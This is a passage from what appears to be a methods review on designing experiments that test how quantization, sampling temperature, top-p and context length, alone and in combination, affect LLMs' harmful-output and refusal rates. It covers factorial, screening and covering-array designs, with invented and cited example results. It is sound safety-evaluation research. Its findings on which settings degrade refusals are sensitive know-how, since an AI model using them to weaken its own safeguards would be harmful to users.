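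The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of context length alone, because extra examples add harmful material as well as tokens, and the effect of both depends on the layout. All runs used temperature 0 and models of at most 14.8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to sampling or to larger models.

A companion experiment crossed quantization with eight kinds of multi-turn conversation. Banterhearts Research Lab reports that quantization changed the harmful output rate within each kind, and concludes from this that quantization and conversation type interact. But all eight tests could be significant without any interaction, as they would be if quantization added 20 percentage points to the rate in every kind and in direct requests.

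The report found no significant difference between the effect of quantization in conversations and its effect in direct requests (p = 0.702). This is weak evidence that no interaction exists, because the labels were poor. Agreement between the two judge models was only 0.104, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the report estimates an uncertainty of about 15 points either way in its harmful output rates.

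### Which pairs of settings have testers crossed?

Most other studies that vary several settings either change them together or hold one fixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests models with up to four bundles of temperature and top-p:

| Bundle | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Low-Creativity | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| High-Risk | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Chaos | 1.3 | 1.0 |

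The first and last bundles have the same top-p, so comparing them shows the effect of temperature without top-p filtering. No two bundles have the same temperature, so isolating the effect of top-p requires assuming how temperature affects the results between the tested values. An interaction between the two settings is even harder to estimate.

*SafeChain* (2025) reports on temperature, top-p and top-k in models that write out their reasoning. The safety score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2, while changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect. These are the effects of each setting separately, and top-p or top-k may still matter at a higher temperature even if it has little effect at a lower one.

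La Rosa crossed eight decoding configurations with temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, but measured accuracy, not safety. Safety tests could borrow its screening step, which tested six additional models by varying temperature alone, without any filter, and ran the full set of decoding configurations only on the three that deteriorated. This saves many runs when filters mainly repair damage from high temperature, but in a safety test it could miss a model whose output becomes harmful only once a filter makes it readable.

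Fu and colleagues varied context length but kept each model's sampling settings fixed. This makes the effect of length easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether that effect changes with temperature. They used recommended sampling settings for open models and temperature 0 for closed models without a recommendation, so differences between models may partly reflect these settings.

The table lists the six possible pairs of the four main settings, with weight and cache precision grouped together.

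| Pair | Crossed in a safety test? | Models and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and temperature | Yes | Prasad and Pal: nine models, with a different quantization method at each bit width. Xu and colleagues: cache precision in four models, with one sampling recipe |
| Precision and decoding method | Partly | Chen and colleagues: Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with two values each of top-k and top-p and no error bars |
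| Precision and context length | Partly | Xu and colleagues: cache precision, with up to 8,192 filler tokens. Banterhearts Research Lab: weight precision in models up to 14.8 billion parameters, with length and content changing together |
| Temperature and decoding method | Not cleanly | *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*: 61 combinations of model and bundle. La Rosa: a proper crossing, but for accuracy |
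| Temperature and context length | None found | Fu and colleagues varied length in 15 models but held temperature fixed |
| Decoding method and context length | None found | No safety test among these studies |

None of these studies reports fully crossing three or four of the settings, though others may have done so. The largest gap is in long contexts, which no test here combines with different sampling temperatures. An operator who serves long documents from a quantized cache at temperature 0.7 has evidence about each choice separately but almost none about the combination.

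## How does a fractional factorial design separate effects with fewer runs?

Testing every combination of five settings at two levels each takes 32 configurations. A fractional factorial design tests only some of them. With the right 16, a tester can estimate all five main effects and all ten interactions between pairs of settings. These estimates are reliable only if interactions among three or more settings are small, which may not be true of refusals.

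### From signs to effects

Statisticians code the two levels of each setting as −1 and +1, which tables shorten to − and +. They call each tested configuration a run. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example from SKF, a Swedish bearing manufacturer. SKF engineers modified three features of a bearing and measured how long it lasted in all eight combinations.

| Run | Heat treatment (A) | Ring shape (B) | Cage design (C) | AB | Life in hours |
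|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | 17 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | 26 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | 25 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | 85 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 19 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 16 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 21 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 128 |

A contrast is the average of the runs with a + in a column minus the average of those with a −. The contrast for heat treatment is its main effect, 63.75 − 20.5 = 43.25 hours. Each sign in the AB column is the product of the signs of A and B, and the column's contrast is 62.25 − 22 = 40.25 hours.

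For an interaction, the contrast is half the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the other. The new heat treatment added 3 hours to bearing life with the standard ring and 83.5 hours with the modified one, a difference of 80.5 hours, so the contrast is 40.25 hours. An engineer who changed one feature at a time would have measured lifetimes of 26, 25 and 19 hours, compared with 17 for the original bearing. Adding the three gains to 17 predicts 36 hours with all three changes, but the bearing with all three lasted 128 hours.

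A linear model with main effects and two-factor interactions puts all these contrasts in one equation:

y = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

Here y is the outcome, such as a harmful output rate or its log-odds, each x is −1 or +1, and ε is noise. Each coefficient is half the matching contrast because x changes by 2 when it moves from −1 to +1 (Pashley and Bind, 2021, *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*).

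### Half the runs

To test three factors in four runs, an experimenter can write out all combinations of A and B and set C to the product of their signs. The rule C = AB is called a generator. In the SKF data, this selects runs 2, 3, 5 and 8, with lifetimes of 26, 25, 19 and 128 hours. The contrast for cage design is 73.5 − 25.5 = 48 hours.

In the full experiment, the effect of cage design was only 7.75 hours. The other 40.25 hours come from the interaction between heat treatment and ring shape, which has the same column of signs as cage design in these four runs. Pashley and Bind show that, in general, the expected value of an estimate in a fractional design is the effect of interest plus all the effects aliased with it, some possibly with their signs reversed.

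Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives the defining relation, I = ABC, where I is a column of plus signs. Multiplying any effect by ABC and cancelling letters that appear twice gives its alias, so A is aliased with BC.

With four settings, the usual generator is D = ABC, so I = ABCD. Each main effect is then aliased with a three-factor interaction, but AB is aliased with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. The example below uses invented rates of harmful output for this design.

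| 4-bit weights (A) | Quantized cache (B) | High temperature (C) | Long context (D) | AB | CD | Harmful output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | + | 13% |
| + | − | − | + | − | − | 17% |
| − | + | − | + | − | − | 15% |
| + | + | − | − | + | + | 27% |
| − | − | + | + | + | + | 19% |
| + | − | + | − | − | − | 19% |
| − | + | + | − | − | − | 17% |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | 33% |

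The main effects are 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. The AB and CD columns are identical, so both give the same contrast of 6 points. Either the two kinds of quantization compound each other (AB), or high temperature is worse in long contexts (CD), or both interactions contribute. Sending more prompts through these eight configurations would make the 6-point estimate more precise, but would not show which pair causes it.

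An operator who plans to use 4-bit weights, a quantized cache and long contexts at low temperature needs to know which interaction accounts for the 6 points, because the eight runs don't include that configuration. Its predicted harmful output rate is 29% if all 6 points come from the interaction between weights and cache, and 23% if they come from the one between temperature and context. In the full 16 runs, the two interaction columns agree in eight runs and differ in the other eight, so the tester can estimate each interaction separately.

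The eight-run design works well when interactions are small. In another experiment that Rocke describes, a team used it to study four process settings, aiming to raise a product's stability to 25. The two largest main effects were −5.75 and −3.75, and no interaction contrast exceeded 0.75. The best of the eight runs reached only 20, but the team then did a few more runs, changing the settings in the direction the main effects indicated, and stability rose above 25 for the first time.

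### Five settings in 16 runs

Sixteen runs can also cover a fifth setting if the tester sets E = ABCD, so that I = ABCDE. The table shows this design for five inference settings. Sampling stays on in every run because temperature and top-p have no effect under greedy decoding.

| Run | Weights (A) | KV cache (B) | Temperature (C) | Top-p (D) | Added text (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 0.7 | 0.9 | 64,000 tokens |
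| 2 | 4-bit | 16-bit | 0.7 | 0.9 | None |
| 3 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 0.7 | 0.9 | None |
| 4 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 0.7 | 0.9 | 64,000 tokens |
| 5 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.0 | 0.9 | None |
| 6 | 4-bit | 16-bit | 1.0 | 0.9 | 64,000 tokens |
| 7 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 1.0 | 0.9 | 64,000 tokens |
| 8 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 1.0 | 0.9 | None |
| 9 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 0.7 | 1.0 | None |
| 10 | 4-bit | 16-bit | 0.7 | 1.0 | 64,000 tokens |
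| 11 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 0.7 | 1.0 | 64,000 tokens |
| 12 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 0.7 | 1.0 | None |
| 13 | 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 64,000 tokens |
| 14 | 4-bit | 16-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| 15 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| 16 | 4-bit | 8-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 64,000 tokens |

The "4-bit" and "8-bit" levels should each be one named build or format. A top-p of 1.0 means no top-p filter. Each pair of settings appears in all four combinations of levels, four times each. Every main effect is aliased only with a four-factor interaction, and every two-factor interaction is aliased only with a three-factor interaction. For example, the interaction of temperature and top-p (CD) is aliased with that of weights, cache and context (ABE).

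The statistical model has one average, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions, so the 16 runs are just enough to estimate these 16 terms. With the same total number of replies, each estimate is as precise as in the full 32-run design. If one setting has no effect at all, the 16 runs form a full factorial of the other four.

Each run in this half changes one, three or all five settings from their − levels, so the half omits the baseline configuration, which has no changes. This is awkward if the operator already uses that configuration. Setting E = −ABCD gives the other half, which includes the baseline but omits the configuration with all five changes.

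The length of the shortest term in the defining relation is the design's resolution, which statisticians write in Roman numerals.

| Resolution | Example | Lowest-order aliases |
|---|---|---|
| III | I = ABC, three settings in 4 runs | Main effects with two-factor interactions |
| IV | I = ABCD, four settings in 8 runs | Two-factor interactions with each other, main effects with three-factor interactions |
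| V | I = ABCDE, five settings in 16 runs | Two-factor interactions with three-factor interactions |

NIST's *Use of fractional factorial designs* recommends low-resolution designs for screening main effects and higher-resolution designs when interactions matter. A tester who wants to know which pairs of settings interact therefore needs a resolution V design or a full factorial.

### Are higher-order interactions small?

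Experimenters rely on three rules of thumb to interpret aliased effects. Sparsity means only a few effects are large. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Heredity means an interaction is more likely when its factors also have main effects.

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) checked these rules on 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 41% of the possible main effects were active, meaning they stood out from the noise, but only about 11% of the possible two-factor interactions were. An interaction was active about a third of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, about 5% of the time when one did, and less than 1% of the time when neither did.

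They also found that most active two-factor interactions reinforced the main effects when an experimenter used those effects to raise the outcome. If the same held for harmful output, two changes that each raise the rate would tend to raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects when combined. Prasad and Pal found mostly the opposite for quantization and temperature, so patterns from other fields may not apply to refusals.

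Hierarchy is the most doubtful of the three rules here. Rocke justifies it by arguing that a straight line or a gentle curve approximates most smooth functions well over a small region, so higher-order terms are small. But refusals can collapse suddenly, as Gemma-2's did between a 3-bit and a 2-bit cache.

A threshold that one setting crosses alone mostly produces a large main effect, which the design can handle. The trouble comes when it takes several changes to cross the threshold. Suppose a model's harmful output rate is 82% when it has 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and a long context, and 2% in every other configuration. Temperature and top-p have no effect. The 16 runs would then give these contrasts:

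| Contrast | Estimate in points |
|---|---|
| Weights, cache, context (A, B, E) | 20 each |
| Weights × cache, weights × context, cache × context (AB, AE, BE) | 20 each |
| Temperature × top-p (CD) | 20 |
| All eight others | 0 |

The apparent interaction between temperature and top-p is really the three-factor interaction ABE, which is as large as the main effects, contrary to the hierarchy principle that higher-order interactions are usually smaller. Analyzing log-odds instead of rates would not help, because with only two distinct rates the contrasts would still all be equal. A similar pattern arises if any one of the three changes is enough to cause the collapse, except that the contrasts for AB, AE and BE become negative.

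By the heredity principle, an interaction between temperature and top-p is unlikely because neither has a main effect. ABE is more plausible because all three of its settings have large main effects. Measuring the harmful output rate at the baseline is a stronger check. The fitted model predicts 22% there, so a measured rate of 2% would show that the model is incomplete.

None of the safety experiments described so far crosses three of these settings, so nobody knows how common such thresholds are. Until there is better evidence, a tester should treat a two-factor interaction from a 16-run design as a strong lead and check it with extra runs.

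### A 16-run experiment on training small models

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this same resolution V design to study training. The experiment trained small language models, each with about 51 million active parameters, and switched five published improvements on or off:

- G, a gate on the output of attention layers;
- M, an optimiser called Muon;
- S, extra normalisation;
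- E, mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token;
- H, a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers.

Each of the 16 configurations ran with two random seeds. The outcome was loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Effect on loss | Mean of both seeds | Seed 0 | Seed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (G) | +0.0018 | +0.0021 | +0.0015 |
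| Muon (M) | −0.0506 | −0.0486 | −0.0526 |
| Normalisation (S) | −0.0194 | −0.0190 | −0.0198 |
| Mixture of experts (E) | −0.0983 | −0.0964 | −0.1001 |
| Hybrid (H) | −0.0365 | −0.0369 | −0.0361 |
| MH or GSE | +0.0122 | +0.0106 | +0.0139 |
| GM or SEH | +0.0116 | +0.0108 | +0.0124 |
| SE or GMH | −0.0111 | −0.0124 | −0.0099 |

The last three rows are the largest of the ten interaction contrasts, and they are similar enough across seeds that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Sengupta estimates a margin of error of about ±0.0043 for a mean, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Four of the five main effects and six of the ten interactions exceed it, so the effects were not sparse, although the gains from the four useful improvements were mostly additive.

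The lack of sparsity also inflated the first noise estimate. With one seed per configuration, the model fits all 16 results exactly, leaving no variation from which to estimate noise. Sengupta initially used a common solution, Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and estimates the noise from their spread. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, nearly six times the 0.0036 estimated from repeated runs. With the larger figure, only E, M and H stood out. Safety testers can avoid this problem by estimating noise from the individual replies, since each run contains hundreds of them.

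However, repeating the runs cannot separate aliases. The hierarchy rule favours GM over its alias SEH because GM involves only two components. But the heredity rule makes SEH plausible, because S, E and H all have clear main effects and G has almost none.

The results for the gate suggest that higher-order interactions do matter. When Sengupta added it to the baseline, with everything else off, loss fell by 0.019. Across the 16 configurations, its average effect was close to zero. Interactions between pairs could in principle explain this, and the seed 0 contrasts allow a check. With the other four components off, the model predicts that adding the gate changes the loss by its main effect minus its four interaction contrasts:

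0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007

If Sengupta's noise estimate is correct, the measured change of −0.019 is nearly four standard errors away from this. Interactions among three or more components most likely explain the difference. Their combined effect at the baseline is about as large as the average benefit of extra normalisation. This result is about training, and inference settings may not behave the same way, but it is a good reason to measure the baseline as well as the 16 runs.

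### Attributing variation to the parts of an AI system

A practitioner can use the same approach on a system built from several components. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that treats each component as a factor, runs the combinations and estimates how much each component and interaction contributes to answer quality. The software currently uses full factorial designs, and fractional designs are planned.

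The test system answered questions with the help of retrieved documents. Each configuration used one of three retrieval methods, one of three models, and a final step that was on or off but never changed the answer. A judge model scored the 18 configurations from 0 to 2 on the same 50 questions.

| Retrieval | Smallest model | Largest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
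| Search with reranking | 1.59 | 1.78 | 0.19 |

The larger model helped most without retrieval. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since scores with the best retrieval were close to the maximum of 2. But the interaction also appeared in log-odds, so the scoring scale doesn't fully explain it. The p-values are less reliable, because the software flagged the fitted statistical model as unstable.

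Retrieval explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. As with the shares in the Banterhearts report, this ranking depends on the levels chosen. One of the three retrieval levels was no retrieval, so comparing two good search methods would have given retrieval a smaller share.

Two features of the software would be useful in a safety test. For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusal, it models the log-odds and gives every prompt its own baseline:

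log-odds of refusal = effects of the settings and their interactions + uₓ

where uₓ is how much more or less likely prompt x is than average to be refused. This lets the analyst compare configurations on the same prompts without treating differences between prompts as noise.

Lukassen and colleagues included a final step that does nothing as a negative control and, as expected, found no significant effect for it. A safety tester could use a spare column of signs in the design to label half the runs "on" and half "off" without changing anything. A large apparent effect would then point to a fault in the test or to an interaction aliased with that column.

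### Separating aliases with extra runs

When an important contrast has two possible explanations, the tester can add runs chosen to distinguish them. One option is a foldover, which repeats the original design with the signs reversed in one or more columns. In the combined design, a term in the defining relation remains only if the foldover reverses an even number of its letters (Li and Lin, 2003, *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*).

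A foldover repeats a design with the levels in some or all columns reversed. Reversing every column of a resolution III design removes the three-letter terms from the combined design's defining relation, so main effects are no longer aliased with two-factor interactions. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) shows that foldover also provides a noise estimate that does not depend on which effects the analyst includes in the statistical model. In the eight-run design with I = ABCD, however, reversing all four columns produces the same eight configurations. Reversing only D gives the other eight and completes the full factorial.

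Li and Lin also describe an experiment on crimp failures at a car company, which shows why it helps to plan for a second stage. The team tested six factors in 16 runs, with E = ABC and F = ABD. All six main effects and several interactions were significant, but many of the interactions were aliased with each other. Even the best foldover, which brings the total to 32 runs, leaves three pairs of interactions aliased. If the team had started with E = AB and F = CD and then reversed E and F, the 32 runs would have separated all 15 two-factor interactions. That first stage would have been harder to interpret, because its main effects would have been aliased with two-factor interactions.

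A full foldover doubles the number of runs, but a semi-fold may be enough. It repeats only half the original runs, with some signs reversed. *On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs* cites a finding by Mee and Peralta that a well-chosen semi-fold usually lets the analyst estimate as many two-factor interactions as a full foldover does.

In the invented four-setting example, the tester could repeat the four runs that used 4-bit weights, switching the context length in each. This brings the total to 12 runs, a version of what NIST calls a three-quarter design. With these runs, the tester can estimate all four main effects and all six two-factor interactions if higher-order interactions are negligible.

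One extra run can sometimes show which explanation is right. In the same example, the two explanations predict rates of 29% and 23% for a configuration with 4-bit weights, a quantized cache, a long context and low temperature. Testing that configuration would favour one of them if no other interaction matters and the run includes enough replies to tell 29% from 23%.

Extra runs usually happen later, when the serving software or the judge may have changed. In the Banterhearts experiments, two nominally identical configurations scored almost 3 points apart. A tester could easily mistake a shift of that size between batches for an interaction when the second batch is only one run. The tester should therefore repeat one or two of the original configurations alongside the new ones.

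For the five-setting design, the most useful run to add is the baseline, tested in the same batch as the other 16. If its rate is close to the fitted model's prediction, that is some evidence that higher-order interactions are small, although several could cancel out at the baseline. If the rate is far off, the tester can run the remaining 15 configurations to complete the full factorial.

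## How can many settings, or settings that cannot all be combined, be covered?

Sixteen runs are enough for five settings, but a real deployment has more. The table lists eleven, each with two plausible levels. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may use to work through a problem before it answers.

| Setting | − level | + level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16-bit | One named 4-bit build |
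| KV cache | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Added text | None | 64,000 tokens |
| Backend | vLLM | SGLang |
| Chat template | Developer's | Hugging Face's |
| System message | None | Operator's |
| Requests handled at once | 1 | 8 |
| Reasoning budget | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Speculative decoding | Off | On |

These settings make 2,048 configurations. Estimating only the average, the 11 main effects and the 55 interactions between pairs would still take at least 67 runs.

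A screening experiment aims only to find the few settings that matter, leaving the details to a later experiment. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, explain that this works only when effects are sparse. They add that experimenters often worry more about missing an active factor than about false alarms, because nobody investigates a factor after dropping it. The same priority makes sense for safety, since a false alarm adds only a few runs, while a wrongly dropped setting could be part of a dangerous combination.

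### Eleven settings in twelve runs

The statisticians Robin Plackett and Peter Burman developed a family of screening designs during the Second World War, for work on an anti-aircraft fuse. Their best-known design tests up to 11 settings in 12 runs. The first run uses these signs:

+ + − + + + − − − + −

Each of the next ten runs uses the previous run's signs shifted one place to the right, with the last sign moved to the front. The twelfth run, the baseline, is all minus signs. Every setting is at each level in six runs, and every pair of settings appears in each of the four combinations in three runs.

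The tester can estimate each main effect by comparing six runs with the other six. The weakness is partial aliasing. Woods and Lewis show that each main effect is mixed with all 45 interactions between pairs of the other ten settings. The estimate includes plus or minus one third of each interaction.

Suppose the harmful output rate rises from 2% to 82% when 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache are used together, and no other setting or combination affects it. The 12 runs would show main effects of 40 percentage points each for weights and cache, and a false effect of 13.3 points, up or down, for each of the other nine settings. The two real causes would still stand out, and sorting the runs by weights and cache would show that the rate is 82% in the three runs with both changes and 2% in the other nine.

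The design does much worse when two settings reverse each other's effects. If the rate is 30% when weights and cache are both changed or both unchanged, and 10% when only one is changed, neither setting has a main effect. The other nine settings falsely appear to have effects of 6.7 points, so the tester would drop the only two settings that matter. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey found that such interactions are rare in published experiments. But Woods and Lewis cite evidence, mainly from industry, that important interactions don't always involve factors with large main effects.

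If only a few settings matter, the same 12 runs can also give some information about how those settings interact. Box and Bisgaard (1992), in *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*, point out that any three of the 11 columns contain all eight combinations of their levels, four of them twice. They reanalysed an experiment on surface defects in car instrument panels, in which three of ten factors stood out, and treated the 12 results as a complete factorial experiment on those three. A safety tester could do the same if the settings dropped from the analysis have little effect.

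### Changing each setting from both ends

Another design uses more runs, but its results are easier to interpret, and it can detect thresholds that are crossed when several settings change together. Woods and Lewis call it a systematic fractional replicate design. For k settings it has 2k + 2 runs: the baseline, each change alone, all the changes together, and all the changes except one, leaving out each in turn. The tester therefore measures each setting's effect twice, once with the other settings at baseline and once with all of them changed.

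In the earlier example with five settings, the harmful output rate was 82% with 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and a long context, and 2% in every other configuration. This design would give the following effects in 12 runs:

| Setting | Effect when changed alone | Effect when everything else is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 points | 80 points |
| KV cache | 0 points | 80 points |
| Added text | 0 points | 80 points |
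| Temperature | 0 points | 0 points |
| Top-p | 0 points | 0 points |

The 16-run fraction produced a false interaction between temperature and top-p from the same rates. Here the tester sees which three settings are involved. A gap between the two effects shows that a setting interacts with something, but doesn't identify what it interacts with. Interactions in opposite directions can also cancel each other out.

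This design gives less precise estimates because each effect is the difference between just two runs, out of 24 for 11 settings. If every run gets the same number of replies, estimating the average of a setting's two effects takes six times as many replies as estimating a main effect equally precisely with the 12-run design. It must also be possible to change every setting at once.

For longer lists of settings, a tester can change several settings together and investigate only the groups that show an effect. The method was first used to find people with a disease by pooling blood samples. It is risky for testing refusals, because one setting in a group can increase refusals while another reduces them, which may hide both effects. Kaya's 4-bit builds had opposite effects in different models.

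Supersaturated designs use fewer runs than there are settings, such as 6 runs for 10 settings. Woods and Lewis report some controversy about these designs, but also evidence that they work when only a few effects are active and those effects are large. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) proposes screening in rounds, with the number of runs depending on the results, and then fitting a curved surface to the remaining settings.

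### Three levels for numerical settings

Testing a setting at only two levels cannot show whether its effect is linear. This matters for temperature because Larsen found that more than half of the rise in unstable labels between temperatures 0 and 1.0 came before 0.3. Jones and Nachtsheim proposed designs that give every factor a low, middle and high level in *A Class of Three-Level Designs for Definitive Screening*. The original construction needs 2k + 1 runs for k factors, so six factors take 13 runs.

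One run sets every factor to its middle level. The other runs come in pairs, one pair for each factor. For example, both runs in the temperature pair keep temperature at its middle level and set every other factor to low or high, with the second run reversing the first run's lows and highs.

The mirroring keeps two-factor interactions from biasing the estimates of main effects. An interaction depends on the product of two signs, which stays the same when both signs are reversed. The interaction therefore adds the same amount to both runs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Curvature cancels too, because squaring a level removes its sign.

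These designs are less informative about the interactions themselves. A model of six factors with all main effects, curves and two-factor interactions has 28 terms, and 13 runs can't estimate them all. The interactions are all partly but not completely aliased with one another, so the analyst can identify a few large ones only if the rest are small. Evidence for each curve is also thin, because each factor is at its middle level in only three of the 13 runs. A sudden collapse between two cache precisions would show up as strong curvature, but the fitted curve would not locate the drop.

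The original definitive screening designs require numerical factors, which suits temperature, context length and reasoning budget but not backend or chat template. Jones and Nachtsheim later added two-level categorical factors. Nachtsheim, Shen and Lin considered these designs too inflexible and developed further versions in *Two-level augmented definitive screening designs*. Even these do not fit a weight factor with four builds, because builds have no natural order and there are more than two.

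### Unequal levels and impossible combinations

The decoding, context and build factors suggested earlier have five, five and four levels. Some of their combinations may also be impossible, as were some of the 448 configurations that Banterhearts proposed. A D-optimal design can handle both problems. A computer constructs it as follows:

1. The tester lists every configuration that can run, and the effects to estimate.
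2. The computer picks n configurations at random and writes them as a matrix X, with a row for each run and a column for each effect.
3. It swaps a chosen configuration for another from the list whenever that increases the determinant of XᵀX, and stops when no swap helps.

The determinant is a single number calculated from the matrix XᵀX. The variances and covariances of the estimates are the entries of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so a larger determinant means less uncertainty about all the effects together. If the determinant is zero, the runs cannot separate some of the effects.

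The three factors make 100 configurations. Main effects and two-factor interactions need 52 terms, so a D-optimal design needs at least 52 runs, plus a few more to check the fit. If one build runs on software that lacks min-p, 10 configurations become impossible, leaving 90. Two of the interaction terms are also removed because they describe combinations that can't occur, leaving 50 terms.

The quality of the design depends on which effects the tester lists. If the tester lists only main effects, the computer may produce a design that does not separate them from interactions. The computer also cannot separate the effects of settings that always change together, as build type and serving software did in Kadadekar's study.

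Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that search documents before answering. They varied eight stages of the system, with two to five options each, for a total of 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees alone. They instead chose a D-optimal design of 242 runs to fit a statistical model with 232 terms, of which one is the average, 22 are main effects and 209 are interactions between the 28 pairs of stages.

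Only 167 configurations ran. Twelve timed out, and Levy and colleagues dropped the 63 that used GraphRAG, a method that adds a graph of linked concepts to the documents. They did so after a separate test of four configurations, in which GraphRAG did not improve search results and more than doubled response time. The test varied one option at a time, so it could not show whether GraphRAG helps in combination with other options, which is the kind of question the study was meant to answer.

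Without GraphRAG, the model still has 212 terms, far too many to estimate from 167 runs. Levy and colleagues write that all 28 interactions can still be estimated, but elsewhere they write that a design of this size cannot support them all.

| Effects | Estimable from the 167 runs? |
|---|---|
| Main effects of the remaining options | Yes |
| One pair's interaction, fitted with the main effects | Yes, but other interactions can distort it |
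| All 28 pairs' interactions together | No |

Collecting more answers from the same configurations would not have helped. For their measure of whether answers were faithful to the documents, Levy and colleagues analysed 4,820 answers from 113 configurations. They later withdrew that analysis as their main test because answers from the same configuration are not independent tests of how the stages combine. Likewise, running extra prompts on the same configuration in a refusal test does not provide independent tests of how its settings combine.

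The broad design was more useful for choosing a pair of stages to study closely. The interaction between rewriting the question and checking the answer seemed to explain about 20% of the variation in faithfulness that remained after accounting for the other effects. Levy and colleagues then tested all 20 combinations of those two stages, with 43 questions repeated three times. The interaction was still there (p = 0.007), but it explained only 3.3%. The largest of 28 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so a similar fall is likely when a safety tester follows up the strongest pair from a screen.

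The study also compared predicted and actual gains. Three changes that each improved search results were predicted to raise the score by 47% together, but the system that combined them gained 17%. That system differed in other ways too, so interactions among the three changes may not explain the whole shortfall. For faithfulness, the improvement predicted from the separate gains was 28%, and the best system achieved 32%.

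Some experiments limit how many options can be active at once. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) design experiments in which each run uses exactly k of p components. They apply this to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B on a mathematics test, with components such as worked examples and instructions to check the answer. Long prompts can weaken reasoning, so a prompt with every component would be a poor test.

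Ordinary factorial designs break a limit on the number of components per prompt, because they include runs with every component on and every component off. Xie and colleagues instead try to use each component equally often and each pair of components equally often. For example, with seven components used three at a time, seven prompts can include each component three times and each pair once. A safety tester could study the parts of a system message this way. But because every prompt has the same number of components, the results show how much better one component is than another, not what adding a component to a prompt would do.

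### Covering every pair

A covering array of strength t includes every combination of levels for any t settings at least once. It is designed only for this coverage, not for estimating effects. The nine configurations below form an array of strength 2 for four settings with three levels each. "Sampled" means top-p is 0.95 and the temperature is as given.

| Run | Weights | KV cache | Decoding | Added text |
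|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | 16-bit | Greedy | None |
| 2 | 16-bit | 8-bit | Sampled, 0.7 | 64,000 tokens |
| 3 | 16-bit | 4-bit | Sampled, 1.0 | 16,000 tokens |
| 4 | 8-bit | 16-bit | Sampled, 0.7 | 16,000 tokens |
| 5 | 8-bit | 8-bit | Sampled, 1.0 | None |
| 6 | 8-bit | 4-bit | Greedy | 64,000 tokens |
| 7 | 4-bit | 16-bit | Sampled, 1.0 | 64,000 tokens |
| 8 | 4-bit | 8-bit | Greedy | 16,000 tokens |
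| 9 | 4-bit | 4-bit | Sampled, 0.7 | None |

A full factorial of four settings with three values each has 81 configurations. The four settings form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, and the nine runs include each of these 54 combinations exactly once. Decoding method and temperature are treated as one setting because temperature has no effect under greedy decoding.

Covering pairs avoids more tests as the number of settings grows. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that covers every pair of levels for ten on-off settings. The formula quoted in the paper gives seven tests for the eleven settings at the start of this section, which have 2,048 possible configurations.

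Higher strengths need many more runs. Covering every combination of three settings in the example above takes 27 runs. The nine-run array includes only a third of those combinations, and it leaves out 4-bit weights with a 4-bit cache and 64,000 added tokens, which an operator short of memory might well use. For 20 settings with three levels each, Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, quote a guarantee that 8,117 tests are enough to cover every combination of five settings.

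When some settings cannot be combined, deleting the invalid tests can leave valid combinations untested. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a word processor with 72 combinations of font effects, where nine tests cover every pair. If text can't be both superscript and subscript, three of the nine tests are invalid. Deleting them would also remove the only test of bold red text, so the tester has to build a new set of tests that respects the rule.

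Rules can also combine to forbid a combination of settings that no single rule mentions. If one build runs only on vLLM and one cache format works only on llama.cpp, that build and that format can't be used together. Wu and colleagues also describe the danger that a forbidden test runs anyway and gives a misleading result. An inference engine could cause this by silently ignoring an option it doesn't support, so the tester should log the settings the engine actually used.

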